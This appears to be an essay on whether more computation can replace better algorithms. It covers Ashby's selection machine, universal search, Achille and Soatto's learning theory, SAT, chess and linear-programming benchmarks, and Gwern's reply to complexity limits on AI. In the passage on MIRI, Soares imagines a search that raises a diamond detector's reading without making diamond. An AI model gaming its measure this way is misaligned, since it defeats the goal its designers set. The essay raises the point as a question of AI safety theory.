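Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, argues that producing answers is easy, and that solving a problem means selecting the right one. His example is the equation cos<sup>2</sup>x + sin<sup>2</sup>x = 1, which is one of about 2<sup>73</sup> strings of 13 symbols that can be made from an alphabet of 50. A child who doodles for long enough will write it down. Colliding air molecules also produce it, if each left or right turn is read as a binary digit, and Ashby calculates that a cubic centimetre of air does so over a hundred thousand times a second. But the child will just as readily write that the sum is 2. Children who learn mathematics become less productive and more selective, because they stop writing the wrong versions.

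Producing the candidates may take no effort, but somebody has to check them. A device that checks a million strings a second needs about 300 million years to check all 2<sup>73</sup>, however fast the air supplies them.

Ashby wanted to amplify selection as engines amplify physical power. A stoker shoveling coal keeps a whole factory running, though his muscles supply only a tiny part of the work. A person can likewise make a small selection that sets off a larger one. Suppose Ashby needs a plumber and knows of only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a 15.6-bit selection. This is also his answer to critics who say a machine can select only what its designer has already selected. The designer picks one of a few possible goals, and the machine finds a way to achieve it among a vast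 number of possible ways.

One part of Ashby's machine makes random changes to whatever the designer wants to put right, and another part stops the changes when the designer's conditions hold. Ashby describes a small working version, the Homeostat, with four connected boxes and four needles. Whenever the needles didn't stay in the centre, the machine changed the settings inside the boxes, drawing on about 300,000 random combinations, until it reached one that kept all four needles stable. Nobody had worked out beforehand which combinations would do this.

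He hoped that a larger machine could do the same for a society. Its designer might ask for fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and more than £500 a year for every family. The machine would then go through ways of organising society until it found one that met these conditions and stayed stable.

This works only if the machine can recognise when the conditions are met, the candidates include a solution, and there is enough time. Its mistakes must also be tolerable. Trying out random economies on a real population would do a lot of harm before the machine found a good one. Ashby recommends searching in a model where possible, though his reason is speed rather than avoiding harm. The astronomers Le Verrier and Adams located Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper, while a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. However, a solution found in a model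 may fail in practice if the model is inaccurate.

Ashby treats time as the most serious objection. If an answer has a thousand parts with a hundred possible values each, there are 100<sup>1,000</sup> combinations. Checking one a second would take about 10<sup>1993</sup> years, and a machine a trillion times faster would still take about 10<sup>1981</sup> years. If the machine can test each part separately, it needs only 100,000 tests, which take a little over a day at one a second. Ruth opens the lock this way, one dial at a time.

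He therefore regards the number of combinations as an upper limit, and expects many real problems to be far easier because their parts are related or separable. His chess example shows how much one such relation can matter. He imagines ten white and ten black pieces with six moves each, and estimates that looking two moves ahead for both sides would take nearly a billion billion years at a million possibilities a second. This estimate is right only if all ten pieces of a colour move at once. In chess one piece moves at a time, so each player has about 60 moves to choose from. That makes about 13 million sequences, which the same machine could check in 13 seconds.

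Ashby's lower limit is the time it takes to write the answer in binary, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of possibilities. The gap between the two limits is enormous, and he concludes that one has to study each problem to find out where in that gap it lies.

### Universal search

Universal search looks for a program that produces the answer, so its upper limit on computation depends on the length of the best method instead of the number of possible answers. This can greatly reduce the computation needed when a short program has a very long output, as with the ten million identical digits.

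The search needs a *verifier*, a procedure that checks whether a proposed answer is correct. It runs programs side by side rather than one after another, because some programs never stop and no general test can identify all of them in advance. A program of ℓ bits gets 1/2<sup>ℓ</sup> of the computer's time, so a 3-bit program gets an eighth and a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024. (These shares add up to no more than the whole if no program is the beginning of another, which a suitable programming language can guarantee.) The verifier checks each output as it is produced, and the search stops at the first correct answer.

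Let A be a program that solves the problem, with a length of ℓ(A) bits and a running time of T(A), including the time for the check. Since A gets one part in 2<sup>ℓ(A)</sup> of the computer's time, it finishes when the whole search has run for 2<sup>ℓ(A)</sup> times as long as A needs by itself. Another program may find an answer earlier, so

search time ≤ 2<sup>ℓ(A)</sup> × T(A).

An ordinary computer can divide its time into rounds. In round i, it runs each program of ℓ ≤ i bits from the beginning for 2<sup>i−ℓ</sup> steps. The round takes at most 2<sup>i</sup> steps. A finishes in the first round that gives it at least T(A) steps, and all the rounds through that one take less than four times the limit above. Interpreting the programs and switching between them adds another constant factor, which the simple formula also leaves out.

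The limit holds for every program that solves the problem, so the program with the smallest product of 2<sup>ℓ</sup> and T gives the tightest limit. This may be a short, slow program instead of the cleverest one. In logarithms the product becomes ℓ + log<sub>2</sub> T, which is why Kosoy's measure includes a penalty for the logarithm of time.

Suppose A has 50 bits and runs in one second. The search may then take 2<sup>50</sup> seconds, or about 36 million years. Prior knowledge worth 30 bits leaves 20 bits to search for, which takes 12 days.

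| Bits still missing | Longest search | On a computer 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 minutes | 0.001 seconds |
| 20 | 12 days | 1 second |
| 30 | 34 years | 17 minutes |
| 40 | 35,000 years | 12 days |
| 50 | 36 million years | 34 years |

Each missing bit doubles the time, so making the computer a million times faster makes up for only 20 bits. If computers doubled in speed every two years, it would take a century to make up for one 50-bit idea. Fifty bits is only about as much computer memory as six typed letters take up. Many useful programs have thousands of bits or more, and no computer could find them this way without a lot of prior knowledge.

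Prior knowledge helps by giving the right program a shorter description. A program that needs to sort a list may take hundreds of bits to spell out how, unless the programming language already has a short name for sorting. Ray Solomonoff, who worked out universal search in detail in the 1980s, saw that a system could shorten its descriptions by reusing pieces of programs that had worked before.

A program-search system called OOPS does this on a small scale. It spends half its time on programs that extend its last successful one and the other half on new ones. After training on simpler tasks, it found a program that solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, for any number of discs.

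The factor 2<sup>ℓ(A)</sup> doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so in theory universal search overtakes any method whose running time grows faster than the best program's. Suppose method B, which takes 10<sup>9</sup> × n steps, is the best program for its kind of problem and is 50 bits long. Universal search then takes at most about 10<sup>24</sup> × n steps, fewer than method A's 2<sup>n</sup> for every size from 87 upwards. But at a billion steps a second, universal search could take about three billion years to solve a problem of size 87.

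Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, asks whether one can replace this exponential dependence on program length with a polynomial one, such as ℓ<sup>2</sup> or ℓ<sup>3</sup>. There is strong reason to doubt it, because that would prove P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. P = NP means that every problem with quickly checkable answers is also quickly solvable. Every n-bit answer has a trivial program that just prints it, is only slightly longer than n bits, and runs almost instantly. If the slowdown grew only polynomially with program length, universal search would therefore quickly find every reasonably short answer that a computer can quickly check.

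In 2002, Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote *Universal Intelligence*, published an algorithm that also searches through proofs, looking for a program that provably solves the problem within a known time. For large problems, it typically takes only about five times as long as the fastest such program. But it also needs a fixed amount of computation that more than doubles with each bit of the proof, and that proof may be much longer than the program. Replacing the missing idea therefore adds computation once instead of on every step, but the total added may be far larger.

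For problems that have a verifier, replacing a missing idea therefore takes at most one doubling of computation per bit of the idea, and feedback like Ruth's clicks can greatly reduce the computation needed.

### Learning as a way to save time

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025), Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto, who both work on AI at Amazon, apply this theory to language models that reason step by step. They start by noting that when a problem has a verifier, a system doesn't have to learn anything to solve it, and learning only makes it faster. For example, it could prove any provable theorem by going through all possible proofs, without ever studying mathematics.

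Language models choose their steps partly at random, so Achille and Soatto need a measure of time that lucky guesses can't distort. Suppose Karl bets that the code starts with 7 and tries only those 1,000 codes. He finishes in a tenth of the time, but has only a one in ten chance of opening the lock. Achille and Soatto divide the time a successful path takes by the probability of following it, and call the result *proper time*. With the bet, Karl's proper time is 1,000 tries divided by one tenth, or 10,000, the same as without it. They show that a suitable search finds the path within about twice its proper time.

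If a solution path h takes T(h) steps and the system follows it with probability 1/2<sup>ℓ(h)</sup>, its proper time is 2<sup>ℓ(h)</sup> × T(h), the same product as in universal search. Suppose the system then learns from data D, which raises the probability to 1/2<sup>ℓ(h|D)</sup>. Dividing the old proper time by the new one gives

speed-up = 2<sup>ℓ(h) − ℓ(h|D)</sup>, or log<sub>2</sub> speed-up = I(h:D).

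I(h:D), the *algorithmic mutual information* between the data and the solution, is the number of bits by which knowing the data shortens the solution's description. The 30 bits of prior knowledge that reduced 36 million years to 12 days are an example. Hints work the same way, so ten useful bits in a prompt make the search about a thousand times faster, which Achille and Soatto compare to cutting it from hours to minutes.

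Achille and Soatto say the result follows by simple algebra once proper time is defined. It depends on comparing the same path before and after learning, so that T(h) cancels. But a learner can also find a shorter path, like the person who notices that the repeated squarings form a cycle and skips nearly all of them. Achille and Soatto discuss such improvements separately, and say that learning to guess familiar paths doesn't give the greatest possible speed-up. For a real model, I(h:D) can also be negative, because data can mislead. If Karl has learned from a hundred locks that people use birthdays, he will be slower to open one with a random code.

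The data can help only as much as the tasks have in common. If past and future tasks come independently from the same source q, the logarithm of the speed-up can't exceed K(q), the length of the shortest program that describes the source. Suppose everyone in a town sets their lock by a secret rule that takes 20 bits to describe. Then even a complete record of past codes can't make Karl more than about a million times faster.

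Achille and Soatto think human writing has no such ceiling. They assume a version of Hilberg's law, according to which the information that two stretches of text share keeps growing with their length n, in proportion to n<sup>β</sup>. For natural language, β is about 0.8. From this they derive that training on n tokens (pieces of text about the size of a word) speeds up a solution of T tokens by

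T<sup>β</sup> − β × T / n<sup>1−β</sup> bits.

Longer solutions therefore gain more from learning. But the formula requires far more data than the roughly 100,000 training tokens that their worked example gives for solutions of 10,000 tokens. By the formula, a model trained on that many tokens learns only about half of the roughly 1,600 bits it could use, and reducing the shortfall to one bit takes about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> tokens. The example uses an exponent of 1.25 where the formula gives 5. Achille and Soatto call their figure a clear underestimate for training from scratch, but for other reasons.

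### Do savants show that large models will stop being intelligent?

A system with unlimited time doesn't need to learn. If its training rewards only correct answers and doesn't penalize time, it can earn the full reward by exhaustive search. Achille and Soatto call such a system a *savant*. If the search takes time L without learning and the system has a time budget of T, it has to learn at least log<sub>2</sub>(L/T) bits. This minimum falls as T grows and reaches zero when T equals L.

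*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* therefore predicts that as models and their time budgets grow together, the amount learned will first rise and then fall. In a Princeton talk of the same title, Soatto says that inference at the limit of this growth "involves no intelligence at all".

This conclusion is stronger than the theorems, which show only that a system with enough time *can* get full marks without learning anything. Training may still produce a system that has learned a great deal, since that system also gets full marks and the reward doesn't favour either one. Which one it produces depends on how the training works, which the theorems don't cover.

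The limit is also extremely far away for hard problems. For the 50-bit program in the table, a system given a whole day per problem still has to get nearly 34 bits from something other than search. Achille and Soatto's example of brute force is chess, where a full search would take vastly longer than the age of the universe, so a system that plays well within a few minutes isn't a savant in their sense.

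Information also differs from intelligence. Suppose somebody gives Karl a slip of paper with the code on it. The paper contains all 13.3 bits he needs and makes him up to 10,000 times faster, but his method for opening locks is no better. Ruth might work out how the mechanism jams without having seen another lock. She would get no credit for information from past data, even though her method is better than Karl's. Averaging over many new problems helps in Karl's case, because the slip is useful for only one lock, but it doesn't help in Ruth's.

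Achille and Soatto suggest measuring intelligent behaviour by success per unit of time or computation. This is a version of Yudkowsky's ratio and changes with the budget in the same way. Their proposal to penalise time during training is more convincing, since a system that has to be quick can't get the highest score by brute force.

The other half of their theorem also holds up well. If a system quickly solves a problem that would take a blind search millions of years, it must have some information about the solution or a shorter way to reach it. That information may come from training data, a hint or the people who designed the system.

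All of this applies only to problems with a verifier. In the journal version of *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2026) call this restriction "admittedly narrow", because in most real problems a system also has to learn from data what counts as a good answer.

### What brute force needs before it can start

Brute force needs only enough time when a program can check each attempt, as with code that has a set of tests or a theorem that has a proof checker. Other problems have slow tests. If each check in the table's 20-bit search took a day instead of a second, the search could take about 2,900 years instead of 12 days. A faster computer wouldn't help much if the delay came from a laboratory experiment.

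Some tasks require the best possible answer, and the system may never be able to tell when to stop searching for it. A yes-or-no verifier can confirm that a bridge design is strong enough, but not that no better design exists. Achille and Soatto suggest stopping when the expected improvement no longer justifies searching further. To do this, the system has to learn from experience to predict how much a longer search is likely to improve the answer.

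The test also has to match what people want. An epidemic that killed most of the population could satisfy all of Ashby's conditions for unemployment, crime and income. The designer would have to exclude that outcome and every other unwanted one, and a longer search gives the machine more chances to find one the designer forgot. Searching for a better test would also require a way to recognise a good test.

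The history of machine chess shows how important it is to know what to compute. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine then on show in America. He correctly concluded that a person was inside, but one of his reasons was that machines can't play chess. He argued that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while in chess no particular move has to follow another. He also thought a true chess machine would always win, because merely extending the principle that let it play a game would let it win every game.

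In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, explained how a computer could play chess. In principle, it can follow every possible continuation to the end of the game, mark each ending as a win, a draw or a loss, and work backwards, assuming that both players always choose what is best for them. This gives the best move in any position, so Poe was wrong that chess can't be a calculation. Poe was also wrong that it is a small step from playing to always winning. Shannon estimated that there are about 10<sup>120</sup> possible games, which would take about 3 × 10<sup>106</sup> years to go through at a million games a second. He proposed that the computer look only a few moves ahead and estimate how good the resulting positions are.

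A faster machine wouldn't have helped Poe, because he couldn't have said what it should calculate. After Shannon, the remaining problem was to get good moves from limited computation. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match 47 years after Shannon's paper.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the theory of safe AI, turned this contrast into a research method, which its co-founder Yudkowsky calls the methodology of unbounded analysis. Researchers first ask how they would solve a problem with unlimited computing power. If they have no answer, they are confused about the problem itself, and more efficient programs won't clear up that confusion.

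In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Nate Soares, then the institute's director, imagines having a computer the size of Jupiter and wanting as much diamond as possible. Diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms, but Soares says nobody knows how to write a program that would maximize the amount of it, even for such a computer. One difficulty is that the computer receives only readings from its instruments. If it searches for the actions that produce the highest reading on a diamond detector, it may find a way to get a high reading without making diamond.

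The main objection to unbounded analysis is that we may learn very little about bounded solutions from an unbounded one. Wang makes a similar criticism of theories that assume unlimited resources. Shannon's exhaustive search works for the board game Go just as it does for chess, but programs took almost twenty years longer to beat the best Go players than to beat Kasparov, and they needed learned judgement about positions to do it. The unbounded solution was the same for both games, so a lack of one can't have been what held Go programs back. Universal search is an even clearer case, because it solves every problem that has a verifier and a solution, yet we learn almost nothing from it about how to solve any particular problem quickly.

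An unbounded solution isn't always necessary, either. Computers have learned from examples to recognise faces and translate between languages, though nobody has written down an exact test for a face or a good translation. Soares answers that building powerful systems without understanding why they work is dangerous. That is a reason to want an exact statement of the goal, but it also implies that people can build capable systems without one.

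## When does a faster machine fail to make up for a worse algorithm?

Universal search starts with no method, but more often people already have an algorithm that works too slowly. They can either buy a faster machine or look for a better algorithm. The faster machine helps little if the number of steps grows steeply with the size of the problem. Researchers often can't predict from theory how steep that growth will be on real problems, so they have also compared the two options directly, by running old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones.

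### Growth rates

Suppose four algorithms can each handle problems of size 40 in an hour. The table shows the sizes they could handle in an hour on faster machines.

| Steps needed for size n | Today's machine | 1,000 times as fast | A million times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 40 | 40,000 | 40 million |
| n<sup>2</sup> | 40 | 1,264 | 40,000 |
| n<sup>3</sup> | 40 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 2<sup>n</sup> | 40 | about 50 | about 60 |

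An n<sup>3</sup> algorithm needs 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as many steps for a problem ten times as large, so a machine 1,000 times as fast can solve the larger problem in the same time. With a 2<sup>n</sup> algorithm, like method A, the number of steps doubles each time n grows by one. Since 1,000 is about ten doublings, the same machine adds only about ten to the size of problem the algorithm can handle, whether that size was 40 or 400 before.

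*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) gives the history of a simple problem, which is to find the stretch of consecutive entries with the highest total in a list of gains and losses. In 1977 Ulf Grenander proposed adding up every stretch, which takes about n<sup>3</sup> steps for a list of n entries. Better algorithms followed within a few years, and in 1982 one by Kadane needed only one pass through the list. It keeps a running total, resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative, and records the highest total so far. This works because a stretch with a negative total can only lower the total of any longer stretch that begins with it.

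For a list of a million entries, at a billion steps a second, the algorithms take roughly this long:

| Steps needed | Ordinary machine | 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| n<sup>3</sup> (brute force) | 32 years | 12 days |
| n<sup>2</sup> | 17 minutes | 1 second |
| n log n | 0.02 seconds | 0.00002 seconds |
| n (Kadane) | 0.001 seconds | 0.000001 seconds |

The value of a better growth rate depends on the size of the problem. With ten entries, even brute force takes only about 1,000 steps, so nobody would notice the improvement from a better algorithm. Sherry and Thompson calculate that algorithms for finding the stored item nearest to a new one have become about 15 times faster for 100 items, but about 4 million times faster for 100 million items. People also tend to use faster machines for larger problems, so faster machines usually make good algorithms more valuable.

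Growth rates leave out constant factors, such as the billion in method B's 10<sup>9</sup> × n steps, which can matter a lot. In 1990 Coppersmith and Winograd published an algorithm for multiplying large tables of numbers. Its number of steps grows more slowly than in the algorithms in use, but its constant is so large that Sherry and Thompson know of no working version. This seems to be an exception. For 65% of the kinds of problem they studied, Sherry and Thompson could count the steps of the first and last algorithms, and the better growth rates generally didn't come with larger constants.

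### What NP-hardness does and doesn't imply

In the travelling salesman problem, a salesman has to visit every city and return home by the shortest route. With 100 cities there are about 5 × 10<sup>155</sup> possible routes, so no machine could check them all. The problem is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast algorithm for it would provide a fast algorithm for every problem whose answers can be checked quickly. An algorithm is "fast" in this sense if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n<sup>3</sup>. Unless P = NP, no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm.

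NP-hardness restricts only algorithms that find an exact answer every time, even in the worst case, and it describes what happens as problems grow without limit. An algorithm can be far too slow on a few contrived problems but fast on the ones people need to solve. NP-hardness also doesn't rule out quickly finding a route that is nearly the shortest.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives examples of how large the gap can be. Researchers have solved a travelling salesman problem with 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest. They know this without knowing the shortest route because an easier version of the problem gives a length that no route can be shorter than.

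Another NP-hard problem is *satisfiability*, or SAT. A SAT problem consists of variables that can be true or false and a list of conditions, such as "A is true or B is false". The task is to find values that meet all the conditions, or to show that there are none. A problem with n variables has 2<sup>n</sup> possible combinations of values. Yet one program, which plans satellite operations by turning them into SAT problems, solved a problem with nearly 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds without having to undo any choices.

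An algorithm with a better worst case can still perform worse in practice. *Linear programming* finds the best values for many quantities under limits that are all simple sums. For example, it can work out how much of each product a factory should make with the labour and materials it has. The standard simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, can take exponentially many steps on contrived problems. The ellipsoid method never takes that many, but *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports that no version of it has performed satisfactorily in practice.

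None of this means that typical problems are always easy. To find out what a better algorithm is worth, one has to run it.

### Old SAT programs on new machines

SAT programs improved greatly around 2000. Older ones set one variable at a time, work out what follows, and go back when they reach a contradiction. Newer ones also work out which choices caused the contradiction and add a condition that rules out that combination for the rest of the search. Each failure then reveals more, much as Ruth's clicks reveal more than Karl's wrong codes.

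Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared three programs from 1996–2003 with three from 2016–2019. They ran all six on a 1999 computer with a Pentium III processor and on a 2019 computer with a Xeon processor. Each program had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. They solved this many:

| Program | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
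|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

On average, the new programs on the old computer solved 94 problems, and the old programs on the new computer solved 80. Both groups reach 124 if we count every problem that at least one program in the group solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have mattered at least as much as better hardware.

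We can't tell from the table how much of the progress came from hardware and how much from software, because the new computer helped the new programs far more than the old ones. The old programs solved 53 problems on average on the old computer, and the new programs solved 191 on the new one, a gain of 138. If the hardware improves first, it adds 27 problems and the software adds the other 111. If the software improves first, it adds 41 and the hardware adds 97. So hardware accounts for about a fifth of the gain or more than two thirds of it, depending on the order.

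Twenty years of better hardware helped Grasp solve only three more problems, while siege solved 56 more. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 SAT Race, was the best program on the new computer but the worst of the modern ones on the old computer. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers tuned it to modern machines, but they have no firm explanation. The budget curves of these programs cross, so which algorithm is better depends on the machine here too.

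The computer scientist Donald Knuth has written SAT programs in the older and newer styles without hardware tricks, so they test the ideas more cleanly. His program that learns from contradictions solved 31 problems on the old computer. His program that doesn't learn from contradictions, but simplifies the problem first, solved 45 on the new computer, so twenty years of hardware more than made up for the missing idea. But with the same simplifying step, the program that learns from contradictions solved 104 on the new computer.

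The choice of problems probably favours the modern programs. The problems came from competitions held in 2009 and 2012, and developers have often used them to tune their programs. But Fichte and colleagues avoided newer collections because many of the newer problems were too large for the old computer. They warn that other problems or programs might give different results.

### Chess programs on slower and faster machines

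In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a post on LessWrong, Hippke asked how slow a computer could be and still let a modern chess program match Kasparov, whose Elo rating was 2850. He restricted how many positions Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, could examine, and estimated that it would reach Kasparov's level on a desktop computer from 1994. In 1997, Deep Blue needed a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov.

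*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) repeated the earlier work using measurements of how fast Stockfish runs on old processors, which moved the date from 1994 to 1997. Ordinary chess programs on home computers didn't reach that level until about 2006, so the better algorithm was still worth about ten years of hardware. The comparison is rough because the tests didn't reduce the memory to what old machines had, and nobody had optimized Stockfish for them.

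His measurements also give a budget curve. Each row here has a sixteenth of the computation of the row above.

| Positions examined per move | Rating of Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

The same sixteenfold increase adds 899 points at the bottom of the range and 97 at the top. The gains shrink sooner for some programs than for others. Houdini 3, from 2013, keeps gaining about 70 points per doubling up to about 4 million positions per move, while Stockfish 8's gains fall below 70 points at about 1 million.

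The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked for the reverse test in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). If developers have mainly fitted their programs to faster machines, slowing down a modern program doesn't show what an old one could do with today's hardware. In Hippke's first attempt, described in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), the old program Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish, so he couldn't tell how far behind it was.

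Hippke then compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish. The 2013 version needed about 32 times as much computation to play as well as the 2021 version, but good processors for under $1,000 had become only about eight times as fast in the meantime. The faster processors provided three of the five doublings needed and closed 30–50% of the rating gap, depending on the rating list. Hippke played only games of half a minute or less, and the result might be different with longer ones.

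Chess programs based on neural networks can be stronger than classical ones on modern machines, but they lose more strength on old ones. Leela Chess Zero needs about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on a 1990s processor, and some networks are too large to run on old computers. Which algorithm is better can therefore depend on the hardware available.

### The production-planning model

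In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology described a linear programming model for production planning that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003, a speedup of about 43 million times. The council attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and a factor of about 43,000 to better algorithms. It credited the example to Martin Grötschel, an optimization researcher in Berlin.

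*Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) describes what appears to be the original test. Robert Bixby helped found the companies behind CPLEX and Gurobi, two leading commercial programs for linear and mixed integer programming. In November 2002 he started the 1988 version of CPLEX on a model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables, which took 29.8 days to solve. The 1997 version took an hour and a half, and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, making it about 43,500 times as fast as the 1988 version.

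All three versions ran on 2 GHz Pentium 4 processors, so the 43,000-fold speedup was measured. The 82 years almost certainly comes from a calculation, because it equals a thousand times 29.8 days. Somebody seems to have multiplied Bixby's result by an estimate of how much faster processors had become. A computer from 1988 might not have had enough memory to hold the model.

The council also gave a figure of about 30,000 for *mixed-integer programming*, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, and Bixby's slides give 29,530 for the same period. This makes it more likely that both of the council's figures came from him. Sherry and Thompson cite Bixby (2002) as the source of the council's data, but that article predates the 2003 version of CPLEX.

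### How far one benchmark generalizes

The production-planning model is a single problem from a period of unusually rapid progress. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared programs from the next two decades on many problems. Hardware became about 20 times as fast, while algorithms became about nine times as fast for linear programming and 50 times as fast for mixed-integer programming. The speed of linear programming algorithms therefore doubled about every six years, whereas in Bixby's test the speed doubled about once a year.

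Koch and colleagues found that results varied enormously between problems. They think their averages greatly understate the progress, because modern programs solve in seconds many problems that the old ones can't solve in any reasonable time. One can't calculate a speed-up if the old program never finishes. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that stopping the old program at a time limit, and counting that limit as its time, makes it look better than it is.

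Bixby's figure for mixed-integer programming is better supported than his figure for linear programming because it is based on 1,852 real problems. By 2017, he put the total speedup from better algorithms since 1991 at more than a millionfold. He estimated that new software on a 1991 computer would run about 300 times as fast as 1991 software on a new computer.

One of Bixby's examples shows that a faster machine can be no help at all. The task is to make x + y as large as possible, where x and y are whole numbers, positive or negative, and 2x + 2y is at most 1. The standard method first ignores the whole-number rule and finds an answer such as x = ½, y = 0, with a total of ½. It then splits the problem into the cases where x is at most 0 and where x is at least 1, and solves each. But x and y have no limits, so the method can always reach ½ again with other fractions, and the splitting never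 ends. Dividing the condition by 2 shows that x + y is at most ½. Since x + y is a whole number, the largest possible total is 0.

Recently, linear-programming software has begun to use graphics processors, which carry out thousands of simple operations at once. *cuPDLPx* (2025) describes a program that combines changes to the algorithm with an implementation built for these chips. When developers improve the two together, there is no fair way to test the algorithm on an old machine. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives only a combined figure for mixed-integer programming, a speed-up of between a thousand and a million times since the early 2000s.

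Sherry and Thompson criticized the council for drawing a general conclusion from linear programming. They went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and found 113 important kinds of problem. For each, they calculated how much the best growth rate had improved since the first algorithm and compared the yearly improvement with that of hardware.

| Size of problem | Kinds of problem where algorithms improved faster than hardware | Median yearly improvement in algorithms |
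|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Rates of improvement varied widely around the median. For nearly half of the problems, algorithms improved little or not at all, sometimes because the first algorithm was already the best possible. For another 14%, they improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, mostly because somebody replaced an exponential algorithm with a fast one. Algorithms improved in rare, large jumps, unlike hardware, which improved smoothly.

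These figures cover only the worst-case performance of exact algorithms. Modern SAT programs are still exponential in the worst case, so the progress that Fichte and colleagues measured would count as zero here. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked at practical performance and found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50–100% as large as gains from hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reviews several of these comparisons and makes a similar estimate for language models, where training complicates the question.

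### Does complexity limit what any AI can do?

Some critics of predictions about very powerful AI argue that it will be limited by how fast the work grows as problems get harder. The writer and technologist Ramez Naam points out that computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s, but simulating chemistry is still hard. He suggests that designing intelligence may be similar. If the work grows with the square of the intelligence wanted, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only a mind √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That is 70% of the AI's own level, so each new AI would be less intelligent than the last.

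Gwern replies that this makes no sense as it stands, because the AI could copy itself and get 100%. He then reconstructs a more careful version of the argument, though he rejects every step of it. In this version, most important tasks are NP-hard or worse, so even the best agent can solve only small cases. A more intelligent agent can therefore handle only slightly larger cases, gets only slightly greater rewards, and makes little difference in the long run.

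He answers the claim about NP-hard tasks mainly by arguing that agents don't have to solve them exactly or in general. They can accept an approximate answer, or use an algorithm that suits the data they have. One of Naam's examples was protein folding, which can take exponential time to calculate exactly. The AI system AlphaFold 2 now predicts the shapes of most proteins well enough to be useful, without simulating how they fold. An agent can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that is poor at finding its way can follow lines or barcodes that people have put on the floor.

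Approximating and specializing are better methods, so this part of the reply supports cleverness over brute force. Changing the problem also takes an idea, though the barcodes cost money too.

Gwern also argues that complexity theory ignores constant factors. Two agents can face the same growth rate while one is thousands of times faster because of better code or special chips. He adds that a powerful agent can acquire more computers, and that a thousand or a million times the resources can overcome the growth rate. This argument works much better for some problems than for others. A million times the computation lets an n<sup>3</sup> algorithm solve problems a hundred times as large, but it adds only 20 to the problem size that a 2<sup>n</sup> algorithm can handle. The 2<sup>n</sup> case is close to what the critics claim.

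He then questions whether a small advantage must have small effects. As of 2016, the best chess program had a rating of 3358, and Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was 2882. By the Elo formula, the program should score 94% against him in a single game and, ignoring draws, win 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, an extra 1% a year on a billionaire's fortune is a great deal of money.

This is the strongest part of the reply, and it applies whether an agent's advantage comes from a better method or more hardware. Large amounts of computation can be worth buying even when each addition brings less than the one before, but only if there is a competition to win or the gains accumulate. This doesn't help an agent that can't solve the one problem it has to solve.

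Gwern's example from biology is a less convincing defence of resources. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat, and he thinks each added neuron must have helped less than the one before, yet humans went to the moon. But human brains may also be better organized than cats' brains, and humans have language and can build on what earlier generations learned, so we can't credit the difference to the number of neurons alone.

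The complexity argument is strongest for problems that seem to be hard in nearly every case and for which an approximate solution is useless. Modern ciphers rely on such problems. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, and a machine that tests a billion billion of them a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. A machine 1,000 times as fast would still need 11 billion years, and adding ten bits to the key would cancel that gain. But Gwern notes that the US National Security Agency has many ways to read encrypted messages without breaking the cipher, such as intercepting computers in the post and planting hardware in them, or obtaining the keys by court order.

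## Can computation make up for missing data or a bad starting assumption?

Extra computation often can't make up for missing data, although data can save computation, as when a spy agency gets a cipher key by court order instead of working it out. A learner that starts from a bad enough assumption may never correct it, even with unlimited computation.

### Data that no computation can replace

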